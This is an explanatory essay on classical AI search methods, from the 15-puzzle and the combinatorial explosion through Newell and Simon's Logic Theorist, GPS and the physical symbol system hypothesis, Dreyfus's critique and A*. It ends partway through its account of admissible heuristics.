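# Classical AI search methods and the expectation that they would lead to general intelligence

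## What is search in AI, and why does it explode?

In artificial intelligence, search means generating candidate solutions, or partial solutions, one after another until one passes a test. A search program needs a way to generate candidates and a way to recognise success, but it does not need to know the answer in advance. The same method can be used to plan a route, prove a theorem or choose a chess move.

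Search programs were central to AI research for much of the period from the 1950s to the 1990s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie-Mellon University, wrote in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture published in 1976, that in the first decade or so the study of problem solving was almost synonymous with the study of search. They were among the researchers who expected this work to lead to general intelligence, roughly the ability to act appropriately across the range of situations that people can handle. Other researchers built search programs because they wanted a good tool for one job. The general AI systems of the 2020s are large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, which came from a different line of research. Search is still used, though. According to an essay from the Computer History Museum, GPS apps commonly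 find routes with A*, a search algorithm first written for a robot.

### States, operators and a test

The 15-puzzle, a toy from the 1870s, has all the parts of a search problem. Fifteen numbered tiles sit in a four-by-four frame, leaving one square blank. The player repeatedly slides a neighbouring tile into the blank until the tiles are in numerical order and the blank is in the bottom right corner.

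Each arrangement of the tiles is a *state*. An *operator* turns one state into another, here by sliding a tile up, down, left or right. The *goal test* checks whether a state counts as solved. The states and operators together make up the *problem space*. Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, formally defines operators as partial functions from states to states ("partial" because some slides are impossible in some positions) and a problem as a problem space plus an initial state and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to a goal state.

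Fifteen tiles and a blank can fill sixteen squares in 16! ways, about 2.1 × 10^13, but legal moves reach only half of these from any given start, or 10,461,394,944,000 states. This limit comes from parity. Every slide swaps the blank with one tile, and the blank always needs an even number of slides to return to its starting square, so any arrangement with the blank back in that square must result from an even number of swaps. According to *Solving Problems by Searching*, a set of Simon Fraser University course notes, the first puzzles on sale had the 14 and the 15 exchanged. Sliding can't undo that exchange because it is a single swap, which is an odd number.

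The simplest way to search such a space is *generate-and-test*. In Newell and Simon's account, you state a problem by specifying a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions, and you solve it by running the generator until something passes the test. A generate-and-test solver for the 15-puzzle could write down sequences of slides, carry out each one and check whether it solved the puzzle. Bennett and Dietterich, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, give the combination safe as a pure example. A well-designed safe gives no hint that a guess was close, so someone trying to open it can only try combinations until one works.

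In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 1961 survey of the field, Minsky pointed out that any problem with a clear test for a solution is trivial in one sense, because trying every possibility will eventually find a solution if one exists. He added that for any problem worthy of the name, this search takes too long to be useful.

### The arithmetic of the explosion

How long a search takes depends mostly on the *branching factor*, b, which is the average number of next steps available from each state, and the *depth*, d, which is the number of steps to a solution. If every state has b next steps, there are b possibilities after one step, b × b after two, and b^d after d. These possibilities form a tree with about b^d leaves.

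In the 15-puzzle, a player has two possible moves when the blank is in a corner, three when it is at an edge and four when it is in the middle. The average over the sixteen squares is three, which is the puzzle's branching factor. Chess has a branching factor of about 35, an estimate Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016) use in their paper on the Go program AlphaGo.

| Branching factor | Leaves at depth 10 | Leaves at depth 20 | Extra depth from a computer 1,000 times faster |
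|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59,049 | about 3.5 billion | 6.3 steps |
| 35 | about 2.8 × 10^15 | about 7.6 × 10^30 | 1.9 steps |

A computer that checks a billion leaves a second gets through 3^20 of them in three and a half seconds. It needs about a month for 35^10, and about 240 trillion years for 35^20. The number of possibilities grows exponentially as a problem gets larger or its solution longer, and this growth is called the *combinatorial explosion*.

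The last column of the table follows from the same formula. A machine 1,000 times faster examines 1,000 times as many leaves in the same time, so the extra depth x satisfies b^x = 1,000, which gives x = log 1,000 / log b. Garey and Johnson (1979), in *Computers and Intractability*, compare exponential growth with slower growth. If a method's running time grows as the square of the problem's size n, the faster machine can handle problems 31.6 times as large. If the time grows as 3^n, the faster machine adds only 6.29 to the size. Minsky had made the same point about hardware using chess. He took 10^120 as the number of move choices in a full search, imagined all the particles in the galaxy working as one parallel computer at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, and concluded that the search would still take impossibly long.

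The formula overstates the size of many problem spaces because it counts sequences of moves, and different sequences often lead to the same state. With b = 3, it gives 59,049 sequences of ten slides. *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search* (Korf and Schultze, 2005) reports only 1,948 arrangements ten moves from a start with the blank in a corner, and 1,637,383 at twenty moves. Part of the reduction comes from never undoing the slide just made, which lowers the branching factor to about 2.13. *The Branching Factor of Regular Search Spaces* (Edelkamp and Korf) explains that the exact value takes some work to calculate because the number of choices depends on where the blank is. The rest of the reduction comes from detecting repeated states. A search that cannot detect them would generate 2.5 × 10^17 nodes to reach depth 53, the average length of a shortest solution, in a space with only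 10^13 states.

Noticing repeats requires storing states, though, and the memory needed explodes too. Korf calculated that a typical 1985 computer, storing every state it generated, could fill its memory in about a minute. Twenty years later, Korf and Schultze visited every reachable state of the 15-puzzle by keeping the states on disk. The run took 28 days and 8 hours on a two-processor workstation and needed up to 1.4 terabytes. It confirmed that no arrangement is more than 80 moves from the start and found exactly 17 at that distance. The 24-puzzle, which uses a five-by-five frame, has 25!/2 reachable states, or about 7.8 × 10^24. At the same pace, a complete search would take around 57 billion years.

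### What a heuristic buys

A program can solve the 15-puzzle without visiting every state if it has a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb or estimate that guides search towards likely solutions. Minsky used the word for any method or trick that makes problem solving more efficient, including tricks that occasionally fail. In A*, it has the narrower meaning of an estimate of the remaining cost from a state to the goal. For the 15-puzzle, Korf used the Manhattan distance, which is calculated by counting how many squares each tile is from its home and adding up the counts. The program can then give priority to arrangements with low totals.

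Reducing the branching factor deepens a search far more than using a faster machine does. Chess programs do this with alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once the opponent has a good enough answer to it. The Computer History Museum says this reduces the branching factor from 38 to 6, and sometimes to 3. For the same number of leaves, a program with b = 6 searches twice as deep as one with b = 38. A program that could search ten moves ahead can now search twenty, whereas a thousandfold gain in speed would have taken it to about twelve.

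The search still explodes at b = 6, but later. Newell and Simon wrote that selectivity usually lowers the rate of branching, which postpones the exponential growth without preventing it. Chess programs of their day could grow trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred and still played better. Newell and Simon argued that a system's intelligence should therefore be judged by how well it chooses what to do next, not by how much it searches.

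### Weak methods and the use of structure

The general techniques for controlling search are called *weak methods*. They need little knowledge of the domain, but they also provide little power. One example is hill-climbing, which takes whatever step improves the current score. Another is means-ends analysis, which finds a difference between the current state and the goal and picks an operator to reduce it.

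The 15-puzzle shows how such a method fails. Suppose every tile is in its correct place except that 1 and 2 are swapped, and so are 3 and 4. The total Manhattan distance is only 4. But the blank is in the bottom right-hand corner, so the only tiles that can move are 12 and 15, which are already in the correct place. Moving either one raises the total to 5, so a hill-climber stops. To solve the puzzle, it would have to bring the blank up to the top row and push correctly placed tiles out of the way, raising the total before lowering it. Minsky discussed false peaks like this one, but he thought hard problems usually pose a deeper difficulty, in that most small steps leave the score unchanged and the program wanders without direction.

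Weak methods are attractive because they carry over from one problem to another. The hill-climber can work on a timetable as readily as on a puzzle once someone supplies new states, operators and a score. Laird and Newell suggested in *A Universal Weak Method* that these methods "may form the basic methods for all intelligent systems".

The alternative is to exploit the structure of one domain. Newell and Simon's example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A naive program could generate numbers and substitute them for X. A better one subtracts CX and B from both sides, then divides by A − C. Every step leads towards the answer, so the branching factor is 1 and the search doesn't explode. Bennett and Dietterich describe this kind of improvement as moving information from the test into the generator, so that the generator stops producing candidates that would fail. The improved program is less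 flexible, however. It solves only one kind of equation, whereas a program that generates whole numbers can be applied to any equation with a whole-number solution if someone changes the test.

The 15-puzzle has been solved both by general search and by a method specific to the puzzle. Korf's 1985 program was a general search algorithm that used the Manhattan distance as its heuristic. It found a shortest solution to each of 100 random puzzles, averaging 53 moves, in a median time of 30 minutes. Parberry (2015), in *A Memory-Efficient Method for Fast Computation of Short 15-Puzzle Solutions*, used 4.7 megabytes of tables that work only for the 15-puzzle and solved a million random instances in under a tenth of a millisecond each. Part of the speedup comes from thirty years of hardware improvements, and part comes from not guaranteeing the shortest solution. Parberry's solutions averaged 65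 moves.

Garey and Johnson saw the same divide across computing. They wrote that most exponential-time methods are variations on exhaustive search, while fast methods generally depend on some deeper insight into a problem's structure. For the large class of problems called NP-complete, nobody has found an insight that works in every case. However, their exponential figures describe the worst case, and a few methods with exponential worst cases run quickly in practice. Their leading example was the simplex algorithm for linear programming, a standard way of allocating limited resources.

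### What the different families search through

A problem space can contain things other than board positions. The main families of classical AI program differ in what they generate and what they accept as success. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values of variables that make a logical formula true. An expert system applies rules obtained from human specialists to a narrow task, and genetic programming breeds computer programs by selection, recombination and mutation.

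| Family | What it searches through | What passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| A* | States | A state that meets the goal, at the end of a cheapest path |
| SAT solvers | Truth assignments | An assignment that makes the whole formula true |
| Expert systems | Chains of rules | A chain that links the facts of a case to a conclusion |
| Genetic programming | Programs | A program that performs the task well enough |

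The explosion affects all four families. A formula with 100 variables, for example, has 2^100 possible assignments, about 10^30. The families limit the explosion in different ways, and expert systems relied most heavily on stored knowledge. Their builders believed that more knowledge meant less search, according to the Computer History Museum's summary.

### What "general" means

These methods apply to many problems, but that alone does not make them general. Newell and Simon gave a stricter definition in 1976 as part of their physical symbol system hypothesis, which claims that manipulating symbol structures is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. They meant action with the same scope of intelligence that people show, where "in any real situation behavior appropriate to the ends of the system" can occur and the behaviour adapts to the demands of the environment. They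 allowed for "some limits of speed and complexity", so a general system may be slow and may fail at very hard tasks, but it cannot be confined to one kind of situation.

By that standard, even a perfect 15-puzzle solver scores close to zero, because a person has already defined the states, the operators and what counts as success. Real situations do not come with a predefined problem space, and Newell and Simon acknowledged that how a system could construct one for itself was still an open research question.

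Newell and Simon gave the example of a chessboard that has lost two diagonally opposite corners. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program could try every arrangement of dominoes, which would take what they called heavenly patience. It could instead take account of colour. The two missing corners are the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so the covering is impossible. This approach needs hardly any search, but it depends on first recognising that colour matters. Newell and Simon suspected that this step might itself be a search through possible representations of the problem, and they described that whole subject as "largely unexplored territory".

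## Why did Newell and Simon expect heuristic search to produce general intelligence?

Newell and Simon based their expectation on programs that worked. With Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, they wrote the Logic Theorist, which found proofs in elementary logic. According to KubeDojo's *The Logic Theorist and GPS*, they simulated the program by hand in late 1955 and early 1956, before it ran on a computer, and presented it at a symposium in September 1956. They followed it with the General Problem Solver (GPS), which applied one method to several kinds of task. By 1976 Newell and Simon had generalised from these programs to a claim about what intelligence requires.

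### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist's problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work of symbolic logic. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) compared their difficulty to that of high-school geometry problems. A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem or a consequence of the statements before it. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal but not which are useful, and there are far too many legal sequences to try them all.

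The program had four methods for finding a step in a proof. Substitution replaces the variables in a known theorem to see whether the result matches the target. To prove B, detachment looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tries to prove A. The other two methods, forward and backward chaining, split an implication in two. To prove "a implies c", forward chaining starts from a known "a implies b" and makes "b implies c" the new problem. Backward chaining starts from a known "b implies c" and makes "a implies b" the new problem.

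Newell and colleagues show the methods at work on "p implies p". Substitution fails because no stored theorem is similar enough. The program then tries detachment and finds "p implies (p implies p)", which would prove the theorem if the program could prove p. It can't, because p stands for any statement, true or false. Finally, it tries forward chaining and finds the stored theorem "p implies (p or p)". That leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove, which is an axiom.

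The program kept its search small partly by skipping most of its stored theorems. It computed a short description of each theorem, such as how many different variables it contained, and tried substitution only where the description matched that of the target. This left about a tenth of the list. Within each attempt, it also worked backwards from the target. For example, comparing the first letters of "p implies (q or p)" and the target "r implies (r or r)" shows that p has to become r, so the program never had to generate the other possibilities.

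Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist the axioms and then the first 52 theorems from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in order. The program proved 38 of them, storing each in memory once it was proved. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The computer performed about 15,000 operations a second.

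The program's results depended heavily on what it had in memory. It proved theorem 2.12 in about 10 seconds when it had the earlier theorems, failed when it had only the axioms, and succeeded in 15 minutes when it had the axioms and one helpful theorem. A fuller memory could also slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems in memory but about 15 with the axioms and a single theorem, because the longer list led the program to try more approaches that failed. Hints and the order of problems affect people in similar ways, and Newell and colleagues took this as evidence that the program resembled a human problem solver.

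They also argued that the Logic Theorist owed its success to heuristics and not to the computer's speed. Their main exhaustive method would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes. This comparison was misleading because, at least on this material, a better algorithm beat heuristic search. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus noted in a report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), that a program by Hao Wang had proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics.

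### Means-ends analysis, step by step

The Logic Theorist's methods applied only to logic. With GPS, which appeared in about 1957, Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to separate the method of solving problems from the knowledge needed for any one task. The method was means-ends analysis. GPS found a difference between the current expression and the goal, then looked in a table for an operator that reduced that kind of difference. If the operator could be applied, GPS applied it and compared the new expression with the goal. If not, GPS set a subgoal of making the operator applicable and worked on that subgoal in the same way.

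In one logic problem, GPS had to transform "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". P, Q and R stand for statements, and the operators are numbered rules for rewriting expressions. GPS needed only a small part of the table for this problem.

| Difference | Rule to try | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the parts | Rule 1 | Swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or" |
| Connective | Rule 5 | Turns "A or B" into "not (not A and not B)", or the reverse |
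| Connective | Rule 6 | Turns "if A then B" into "not A or B", or the reverse |

The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* prints the trace of this run, which takes sixteen goals. In outline, GPS does the following:

1. It notices that R is on the left in the starting expression and on the right in the target. This is a difference in order, so the table suggests rule 1, which produces "(if not P then Q) and R".
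2. The right-hand sides now agree. On the left, GPS has "if not P then Q" and wants "Q or P", so the connective is wrong. The table suggests rule 5.
3. Rule 5 needs an expression that already contains the right kind of connective. To apply it, GPS would first have to get rid of the "if … then", which is the difficulty it started with. It rejects this subgoal as no easier than the goal it was meant to serve.
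4. It tries the next entry, rule 6, which turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". The whole expression is now "(P or Q) and R".
5. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. Rule 1 swaps them, and the result is identical to the target.

The check in step 3 keeps GPS from accumulating subgoals that don't lead to a solution. With the table, GPS doesn't have to try every rule on every part of the expression, and it goes wrong only once in this run.

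### The case for a general theory

These programs impressed people partly because psychology at the time had no good explanation of how people solve unfamiliar problems. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes two opposing camps. Behaviourists explained thought through associations learned from experience, which implied that a person facing an unfamiliar problem could only act at random. Gestalt psychologists replied that people can restructure a problem and suddenly see the answer, but they never explained how the restructuring works. Newell, Shaw and Simon set a much stricter standard by requiring that an explanation of how people solve problems be a program that could itself solve them.

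One of the three kinds of evidence for the argument was the range of tasks that programs could handle. By 1976 Newell and Simon could point to scores, if not hundreds, of programs for puzzles, games, scheduling and simple induction, and to newer work on language, vision, speech and the control of robot hands. They wrote that any limits to the hypothesis "have not yet become apparent". They attributed the pace of progress mainly to the field's modest resources and the effort needed to build each new system.

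Newell and Simon also recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, and compared what they said, step by step, with a program's trace. Many of the basic mechanisms of GPS came from such records. Ohlsson considers their analyses of problem solving the most careful anyone has made. One is 95 pages long and covers a single person's twenty-minute attempt at DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit. Newell and Simon reconstructed the person's problem space and the rules that guided each choice, then tested the rules by running them as a program.

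The remaining evidence was that no competing theory had been shown to work. In 1958 Newell and colleagues acknowledged the standard warning that two systems can do the same thing in different ways, but replied that a mechanism shown to work deserves more confidence than one that cannot be shown to work. Newell and Simon repeated the point in 1976, arguing that no one had shown how the mechanisms proposed by behaviourism or Gestalt theory could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. This was a reasonable argument for preferring their theory to the alternatives of the day, but a weaker argument that the theory was true, and it could last only until someone built a rival that worked.

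The evidence suggested that all problem solving was the same kind of process. If a program could represent any problem as a space of symbol structures, and the same few methods could guide search through all such spaces, then building a general problem solver seemed to require only extending existing programs. Simon had already predicted in a 1957 speech that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

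### Two hypotheses, three claims

Newell and Simon stated the theory in two parts in their Turing Award lecture, which they gave in October 1975 and published the following March. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The heuristic search hypothesis explains how the system uses those means.

A *physical symbol system* is a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. The symbols get their meaning from two further properties, designation and interpretation. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression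 designates a process that the system can carry out. In a chess program, for example, one stored pattern might designate a knight on a particular square, and another the procedure for listing the knight's moves.

Newell and Simon also required that any symbol be able to designate any expression. The system must have expressions for all its own processes, and it must be able to create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions must stay the same until something modifies or deletes them, and the system must be able to hold essentially any number of them. General-purpose computers come close to meeting these requirements, and Newell and Simon said that they were not proposing a new kind of machine.

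The *sufficiency* claim holds that every such system, if it is large enough, "can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence". This means that a suitable organisation is possible, but not that GPS was close to it or that researchers would find it soon. The failure of any one program therefore can't refute the claim, while one generally intelligent symbolic program would show that such systems can have general intelligence.

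According to the *necessity* claim, any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. One clear counterexample would refute it. Newell and Simon's main evidence came from psychology, where symbolic models had explained a good deal of human problem solving. But even a complete symbolic account of human thought could not show that every other kind of intelligent system must work the same way.

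According to the heuristic search hypothesis, a symbol system solves problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until it reaches a solution. Newell and Simon reasoned that any real system has limited resources and can explore only a small part of a large space, so it has to choose what to do next. This hypothesis could be false even if the physical symbol system hypothesis is true, since a symbol system might get most of its intelligence from something other than search. The expectation that work like GPS would grow into general intelligence therefore required both that symbols be adequate material for intelligence and that heuristic search be a good way of using them.

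Newell and Simon presented all this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. They also reported that few programs yet performed at an expert level. In chess, some areas of theorem proving, and many games and puzzles, they judged programs to be about as good as competent amateurs. Programs were still far below human performance in tasks that began with complex perception, such as recognising a scene or moving a robot through a room.

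### How general was the General Problem Solver?

GPS was the most direct test of whether one method could serve many tasks. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents an early version in detail. That version handled logic problems and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries.

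George Ernst and Newell then set out to extend the program's range. They worked on the problem of representation, the subject of their conference paper *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967). Their 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, describes eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, symbolic integration, parsing sentences and continuing a series of letters. This was real generality, since the same core program worked on problems that have little in common on the surface.

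The water-jug problem, another of the tasks, shows how much a person still had to supply. The goal is to get exactly two litres in the smaller jug, given a five-litre jug, an eight-litre jug and a tap. The textbook formulation, which *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (2024) uses as an example, represents a state as the current volume in each jug. The operators fill a jug, empty it or pour one jug into the other. One solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, refill the small jug and use it to top up the large one. The large jug has room for only three more litres, so two remain in the small one.

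The jugs can hold at most 6 × 9 = 54 combinations of whole-litre volumes, and a computer can search them all in an instant. But someone first had to decide which actions to allow, and that the volumes matter while the jugs' colour, weight and distance from the tap do not. For GPS, a person also had to define the differences that the program should look for and say which operators reduce them. People had therefore done much of what we would call understanding the problem before GPS started work.

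Ohlsson similarly concludes that GPS succeeded in several domains but was not independent of the task, because someone had to create a new table of differences and operators for each type of problem. The table was also awkward for a psychological theory, because if people learn the table from experience, it can't explain how they solve unfamiliar kinds of problems.

Means-ends analysis turned out not to be a universal human strategy, because people often search forwards, use hill climbing or reason by analogy instead. Ohlsson cites a 1974 study by James Greeno of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which GPS could solve. People in the study solved it in short runs of forward-looking moves, without building up the stack of subgoals one would expect from means-ends analysis.

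Each think-aloud study could explain how a particular person solved a particular problem, but different people used different strategies, and researchers found no good way to combine the results into general laws. Solution times can be averaged across people, but it isn't clear what an average of their strategies would be. Ohlsson concludes that the search for general problem-solving strategies failed, but still regards heuristic search as central to our understanding of how people tackle unfamiliar problems. Ohlsson calls the theory "seriously incomplete" because it doesn't explain where problem spaces and strategies come from.

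According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of his later career identifying and overcoming the limits that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of mind. In his last decade this work centred on the Soar system. By then he had changed his view of where generality came from. Ohlsson explains that Newell and Simon came to attribute it to the *cognitive architecture*, the fixed machinery that runs strategies, and accepted that the strategies could vary without limit.

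### Dreyfus: zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus had attacked the programme early on. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited Dreyfus as a consultant, through a brother who worked there, to evaluate its AI research. In his report, Dreyfus argued that the early successes did not support the conclusions Newell and Simon drew from them.

Dreyfus's argument starts from one of Newell and Simon's own think-aloud records. A chess player remarks that the opponent's rook is undefended, then works through moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus calls the second part *counting out*, the explicit consideration of alternatives, which is what a search program imitates. But the player first had to notice the rook. Dreyfus calls this *zeroing in*, and saw no sign that the player did it by checking the pieces one after another.

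A defender of search could reply that the player checked them unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why unconscious counting, if it is fast and accurate, doesn't continue until the best move comes to mind. He also asked what the player gains, if it isn't good enough, by switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process. He proposed that people have a vague awareness of the whole board, which makes some areas look promising or dangerous before any counting begins.

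Dreyfus found the same gap in work on GPS. To model how people plan, Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted twelve logic operators into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to an expression, and four "inessential" ones. The program could then solve a simplified problem with the essential operators and use the solution as a plan for the full problem. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had done this sorting before the program started, and he thought the sorting was the part that required insight.

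In his report, Dreyfus also questioned whether GPS matched human thinking. In one comparison, Newell and Simon listed five places where the program's trace differed from what the person said. At one point the person realised that an earlier step was a mistake and went back to correct it, which GPS had no mechanism to do. Dreyfus thought that such exceptions should have counted against the theory. That is a harsh standard for a first model of something as variable as human thought. But he had good reason to object when researchers filled the gaps with unobserved mental steps and then treated the completed match as evidence that thought consists of such steps.

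Dreyfus made his best-known point in response to the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he wrote, the first person to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon. Past successes support a forecast only if the remaining problems are of the same kind as those already solved. Dreyfus argued that programs had succeeded where they could feasibly check alternatives one by one, which he called "counting out", and stalled where people rely on something else. If so, the list of working programs was weaker evidence for general intelligence than it looked, even as it grew.

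The report provoked strong replies, including a long rebuttal by Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, which is online at The Daily Papert as *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert accused Dreyfus of treating an inability to imagine how an algorithm might work as a reason to think that no algorithm could. This criticism has held up well. For example, Dreyfus endorsed the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's argument that no imaginable program would let a computer work out which kind of pen is meant by "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toy box. LLMs now handle such sentences routinely.

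Dreyfus was therefore wrong about what digital computers could do, but the objection to heuristic search still holds, because LLMs acquired this ability through training on text, not from a programmer's list of the relevant facts about pens and boxes. Dreyfus had written that the only way to make a computer understand language was to program it to learn about the world, though he had little hope that this would succeed.

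### Stored patterns and the choice of representation

By 1976 Newell and Simon had accepted many of Dreyfus's observations about chess, though they explained them differently. They reported that much of a chess master's skill lies in recognising patterns on the board, each linked to suitable actions. Master-level play might require about 50,000 such patterns. A player who recognises a familiar weakness doesn't need to find it by trying moves.

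Recognition of stored patterns explains zeroing in mechanically, without unconscious counting. The player looks at the board, a stored pattern matches, and the pattern directs attention to the rook. Dreyfus had considered only a rapid search through alternatives or a global awareness that no digital program could have, and not recognition from a large memory.

This explanation weakened the heuristic search hypothesis. If performance depends mostly on 50,000 patterns, the search method contributes less, and the theory must also explain how a system acquires the patterns and selects the ones that apply. Newell and Simon said that experience with systems containing so much knowledge was still "extremely limited". They also suggested that part of people's advantage in perception came from the special-purpose parallel processing of the eye and ear, which was quite unlike the step-by-step search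 central to their theory.

They also conceded that representation matters, since a good problem space can remove nearly all the search, as their puzzle of the chessboard with two missing corners showed. They suggested that finding such a space might itself be a search. That would formally preserve the hypothesis, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. A program that searches through representations needs a way to generate them and a way to tell which are promising, and in 1976 nobody knew how to supply either in general.

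### Do large neural networks refute the necessity claim?

LLMs are now the rival to physical symbol systems that Newell and Simon couldn't find in 1976. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network predicts text well, and nobody writes its knowledge as explicit symbol structures. The resulting systems handle a far wider range of tasks than GPS did. If such a system is generally intelligent and is not a physical symbol system, then the claim that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system is false.

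Newell and Simon wrote that their hypothesis goes far beyond the idea that a universal computer can carry out any well-specified computation, because it makes a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent systems. Symbols have to be part of how the intelligence works. Pointing out that neural networks run on digital computers, which are symbol systems, therefore does not defend the hypothesis.

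A better defence is that the network together with its text and tools is a physical symbol system, although an unusual one. An LLM reads and writes strings of symbols. When it works as an agent, it can also save and revise notes, write a program and run it, which fits the definition of interpretation quite closely.

However, the network produces its text through arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Some of those numbers may well designate things in Newell and Simon's sense, but that test is easy to pass. Even a thermostat has a part whose state makes its behavior depend on the temperature. To count as a symbol system in its own right, the network would also need expressions that stay stable until something changes them, and symbols that it can assign freely to any expression. Its designers did not build these in, so only an analysis of the trained network could show whether it has them.

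The necessity claim therefore matters much less in practice, because it no longer gives researchers a reason to think that they must write the symbols themselves. Whether it is literally true is still an open question. The success of neural networks doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, because it doesn't show that a symbolic program could never have done the same. The two approaches can also work together. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* explores using a language model to specify problems, a task that GPS left to people.

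## What does A* guarantee, and where does it stop working?

GPS could find a solution but couldn't guarantee that it was the best one. A* can, under precise conditions. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael developed it at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) so that a robot called Shakey could find its way around obstacles.

### A route-finder for Shakey

SRI proposed the project in January 1965 as research on automata for reconnaissance. Nilsson later joked about the military purpose, and IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone* reports that someone had imagined dropping the robot on a road in China to count tanks. In *Shakey*, a collection of talks by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), Hart says the researchers instead wanted a test bed that would bring all the subfields of AI together in one system, from planning and vision to learning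 and speech. From 1966 to 1972 they worked on a wheeled rack of electronics that moved among large blocks in half a dozen rooms.

STRIPS, a program by Richard Fikes and Nilsson, decided what Shakey should do. It took means-ends analysis from GPS and described each action by three lists. To move block A from block C to block B, for example, the preconditions are that A is on C and that nothing is on A or B. The delete list removes the facts "A is on C" and "B is clear", and the add list puts in "A is on B" and "C is clear". All other facts stay the same, so nobody has to state that moving a block leaves the doors where they are. According to Kuipers and colleagues, most modern planners still use rules like these, though not the STRIPS program itself.

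A* had the narrower purpose of finding routes. According to the encyclopedia article "A* search algorithm", Nilsson first proposed using the Graph Traverser, an existing method that always continues from the point that seems closest to the goal. Raphael suggested also counting the distance already travelled, and Hart came up with the conditions now called admissibility and consistency.

The inventors' recollections, published in Communications of the ACM, broadly agree with this. Raphael remembers Nilsson showing him an "Algorithm A" in about 1968, but that must be slightly too late, because the SRI technical report by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1967), *A formal basis for the heuristic determination of minimum cost paths*, dates from June of the previous year. Raphael and Hart remember the origin of the star differently. Raphael says it only distinguished the new version from the old one,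 while Hart says he borrowed it from statistics, where it can mark an optimal value.

The most prestigious journals rejected the paper. Hart suspects that their editors sent it to mathematicians, who found theorems about finite graphs of little interest. An engineering journal published it in 1968.

### How the algorithm works

A* searches a graph, which consists of nodes (the states) and steps between them, each with a cost. For every node n that it reaches, it calculates

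f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost still to come. Their sum estimates the total cost of a solution that passes through n. Nodes that A* has reached but not yet explored are "open". The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Pick the open node with the lowest f.
2. If it is a goal, stop and return the path to it.
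3. Otherwise close the node and *expand* it, which means generating all the nodes one step away.
4. Calculate f for each of these and mark it open. If A* already had a path to one of them, keep the cheaper path, and reopen the node if it was closed.

An example graph has a start S, a goal G and two nodes in between, A and B. The steps are S to A (cost 1), S to B (4), A to B (2), A to G (6) and B to G (1). The heuristic values are h(S) = 3, h(A) = 3, h(B) = 1 and h(G) = 0.

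| Node picked | Open nodes afterwards, with f = g + h |
|---|---|
| S | A: 1 + 3 = 4; B: 4 + 1 = 5 |
| A | B: 3 + 1 = 4; G: 7 + 0 = 7 |
| B | G: 4 + 0 = 4 |
| G | Stop, with the path S-A-B-G at cost 4 |

The goal first appears in the second row, at cost 7. A* doesn't stop there, because B is still open with an f of 4 and could lead to a lower-cost route. It stops only when the goal has the lowest f of any open node.

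If we raise h(A) to 9, the algorithm expands S and gives A an f of 1 + 9 = 10 and B an f of 5. It then expands B, reaches G at cost 5 and stops, since 5 is less than 10. It returns S-B-G and misses the lower-cost route through A because it never expands A.

### When the answer is optimal

The second run failed because the heuristic estimated the cost from A to the goal at 9, when the true cost is 3. A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the true remaining cost from any node. Straight-line distance is admissible for road travel, since no road is shorter than a straight line. A heuristic of zero everywhere is also admissible, but it gives no guidance.

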